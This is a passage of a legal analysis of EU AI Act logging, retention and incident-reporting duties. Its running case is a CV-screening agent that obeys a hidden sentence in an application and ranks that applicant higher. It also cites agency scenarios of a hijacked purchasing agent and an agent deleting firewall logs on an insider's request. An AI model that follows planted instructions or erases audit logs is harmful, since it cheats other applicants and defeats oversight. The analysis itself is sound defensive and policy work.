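| The application's text as the agent read it | Unclear | The sentence was there |
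| The recruiter's instructions to the agent | Unclear | The recruiter did not ask for a top score |
| The author of the sentence | No | Who gave the instruction |

The fourth row matters most. Legislators expressly required logs to cover input data for biometric systems but not for hiring systems, which suggests that they did not mean to require it for hiring. But a log can hardly help anyone identify a risk caused by hostile text if it doesn't lead them to the text. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, takes the second view and recommends a log that lets the provider identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour.

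The second view fits the purpose of Article 12 better, but a reference to the stored application might be enough. That would be weaker evidence than the extracted text, because a recruiter who opened the file would not see the sentence.

A provider could therefore comply fully and still be unable to say whose instruction the agent followed. On the narrow reading, the log would accurately record a score, a time and a recruiter's approval, but not the sentence. On the broad reading, the provider could find the sentence in Visser's file, but would need repeated runs to show that it had raised the score. The file also wouldn't show who wrote the sentence, which a recruitment agency or CV-writing service might have added without telling Visser.

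*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share high-risk work, even a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not satisfy Article 12, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A record of how the people and AI interacted would help here by preserving what the recruiter had asked for. But the argument is an ambitious reading of the law, since Article 12 does not mention delegation.

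### Dates after the 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed most of these duties but did not reword the articles on logging, retention or cybersecurity.

| System | When the logging, retention and cybersecurity duties apply |
|---|---|
| Hiring agents and other uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
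| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption in the third row is large because it covers every copy of the same type and model. If the supplier sells its first screening agent in November 2027, the transport company could buy another copy in 2029 that has no Article 12 logging. The exemption may not last long for software that changes often, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change in design.

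Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, is outside the postponed part of the Act, so it formally applied from 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed part. The exemption for older systems also applies to everything in the Act except its prohibitions. So a supplier with a screening agent on the market in December 2026 probably has no duty to report such incidents yet.

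A harmonised standard could settle what an Article 12 log must contain, because providers that follow one published in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to comply. A draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was circulating in 2025, but in July 2026 legislators still cited the late arrival of standards as a reason for the postponement. Without a harmonised standard on logging, each provider has to decide for itself whether "events" include the text its agent reads.

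### Six months of logs

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

The phrase "under their control" could exclude the most useful records. If the agent runs on the supplier's servers, the transport company may hold little more than the shortlist. If the supplier rents its model from another company, that company may have the only complete copy of each prompt. As amended, Article 25 requires the supplier and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. The supplier could use that agreement to get access to the prompts, although Article 25 doesn't mention logs.

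Six months may also be too short, since Bakker has no reason to complain until somebody discovers the trick. The EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep any data it considers necessary, and it would supervise the supplier if the supplier had also developed the model. But an order can't recover logs a company has already deleted.

### Reporting a serious incident

A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Article 73* normally sets the deadline at 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives a two-day deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the first report can be incomplete, but the provider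 must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under the Commission's draft guidance, even an indirect causal link is enough, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

Bakker's lost interview probably would not count as a serious incident. Serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Losing a place to a cheat is unfair but doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. If the hidden sentence had told the agent to mark down everyone over 50, the result could be age discrimination, and the provider might well have to report it.

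Even then, the report would depend on whether the agent contributed to the harm, not on who had instructed it. That makes sense for an urgent warning, because authorities may need to stop the system before anyone has traced the sentence. But the deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and a log that contains only plausible scores gives the provider little reason to suspect anything.

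### Advice from governments and AI developers

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, covers similar ground in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Both are advice, with no penalty for ignoring them.

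| | Government agencies | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Give each agent its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry | An open problem, because common login standards assume "a single authenticated principal" |
| Permissions | Grant the minimum and check it again at each request | Grant the minimum, perhaps task by task |
| Logs | Record the tools used and the information retrieved, and deny agents write access | Deployers keep audit logs "where appropriate" |
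| Developer's part | Build in identity, logging and points of human control | Anticipate likely uses and defend the model against prompt injection |
| Deployer's part | Monitor, audit and require approval for high-impact actions | Isolate the agent, limit its access and monitor it |

The agencies ask for much more from logs, and they describe the wrong-principal problem directly. In one scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's authority to alter contracts and approve payments. The resulting audit logs "appear legitimate" and delay detection. In another, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

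Their advice to record what an agent retrieves would preserve the sentence in Visser's application, provided the log kept the file's text and not just its name. Following the advice on identity would make no difference, because nobody impersonated the agent.

The Forum's phrase "where appropriate" leaves the decision to the deployer. The Forum describes auditable records of inputs, reasons and approvals as "a possible future state". This is too cautious, since software can already save an agent's inputs. The Forum's members would bear some of the cost of a stricter rule. But the Forum is more candid about human approval, warning that people who click through requests may create only an illusion of oversight. The recruiter who accepted Visser's place on the shortlist may have clicked through in this way.

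The Forum also discusses a proposal that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. This would do a lot to prevent theft. But the screening agent could still rank Visser first without any outside connection, because the harm comes from the score it gives.

The agencies go further and say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An employer who took that literally would probably not let an agent screen applications.

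### Do the rules assume truthful logs?

Alzahrani and Alaskar argue that record-keeping duties such as the AI Act's depend on the entries being true. Their original Connexin ledger recorded forged messages as genuine. The wording of Article 12 supports their argument, because it requires a system to be able to record events but doesn't expressly require it to verify the names in the log or protect the entries from alteration. The agencies' guidance relies less on the entries being true, because it recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

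Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 15 supplies the missing duty. Article 15(5), as reproduced by activemind.legal, requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. If one agent in a high-risk system could send messages in another agent's name, the provider would arguably breach Article 15 even if its log satisfied Article 12.

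This is a good answer to forgery, but it is less convincing for a fault that nobody exploited, such as the missing file names in Copilot's log. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems should also be resilient to "errors, inconsistencies and faults". But a system can score every applicant correctly and still keep a poor record of how it did so. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses robustness in terms of unintended changes in a model's outputs, whether or not an attacker caused them, and an audit trail isn't an output in that sense.

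Article 15 would require the supplier to have appropriate protection against the hidden sentence in Visser's case, because it is an input designed to make the model err. But the agent could still obey the sentence even if the supplier took sensible precautions. The log might then omit the sentence even though every entry was true. Article 15 makes such an attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't say what evidence must survive if the attack succeeds.

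The Commission could close much of this gap without new legislation, because the Act already provides for guidelines on how Articles 12 and 15 apply. The guidelines could specify that when an agent reads material from outsiders, its log must identify each item and link to the text the model received.

### Four hundred applications in a log

Such a rule would reduce the privacy of the other 399 applicants, because a full log would copy their addresses and work histories, and sometimes details of illness or pregnancy, into a second store. The European Union's amendments confirm that data protection law applies to personal data handled under the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary.

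Complete logs also raise a security concern. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents bring together prompts, company documents and access keys, which makes them attractive targets. A complete log would contain much of the same material. The agencies also note that agents' logs can be so large and repetitive that useful signals are hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to monitor agents without compromising users' privacy as an open research problem.

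The company could reduce the duplication by keeping each application in the recruitment system and logging only a reference and a hash. This works only if the deletion dates match. If the company deletes applications after three months and logs after six, the log will refer to deleted applications for its last three months.

It could also keep a longer-lasting copy of only the suspicious applications. Ordinary software can compare the text an agent extracts with the text visible on the page and save the file when they differ. This check would catch white type on a white background, and few honest applicants would have their files kept longer, but it would miss an instruction in plain view.

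Data protection law also lets applicants ask a company to erase their data, and Visser could do so after the appointment. The company could refuse if it needed the application for a legal claim or if another law required it to keep the file. But if it suspected nothing, it would have no claim in mind, and Article 12 does not clearly require it to keep the text. It might then lawfully delete the only copy of the hidden sentence at the request of Visser, who benefited from it.
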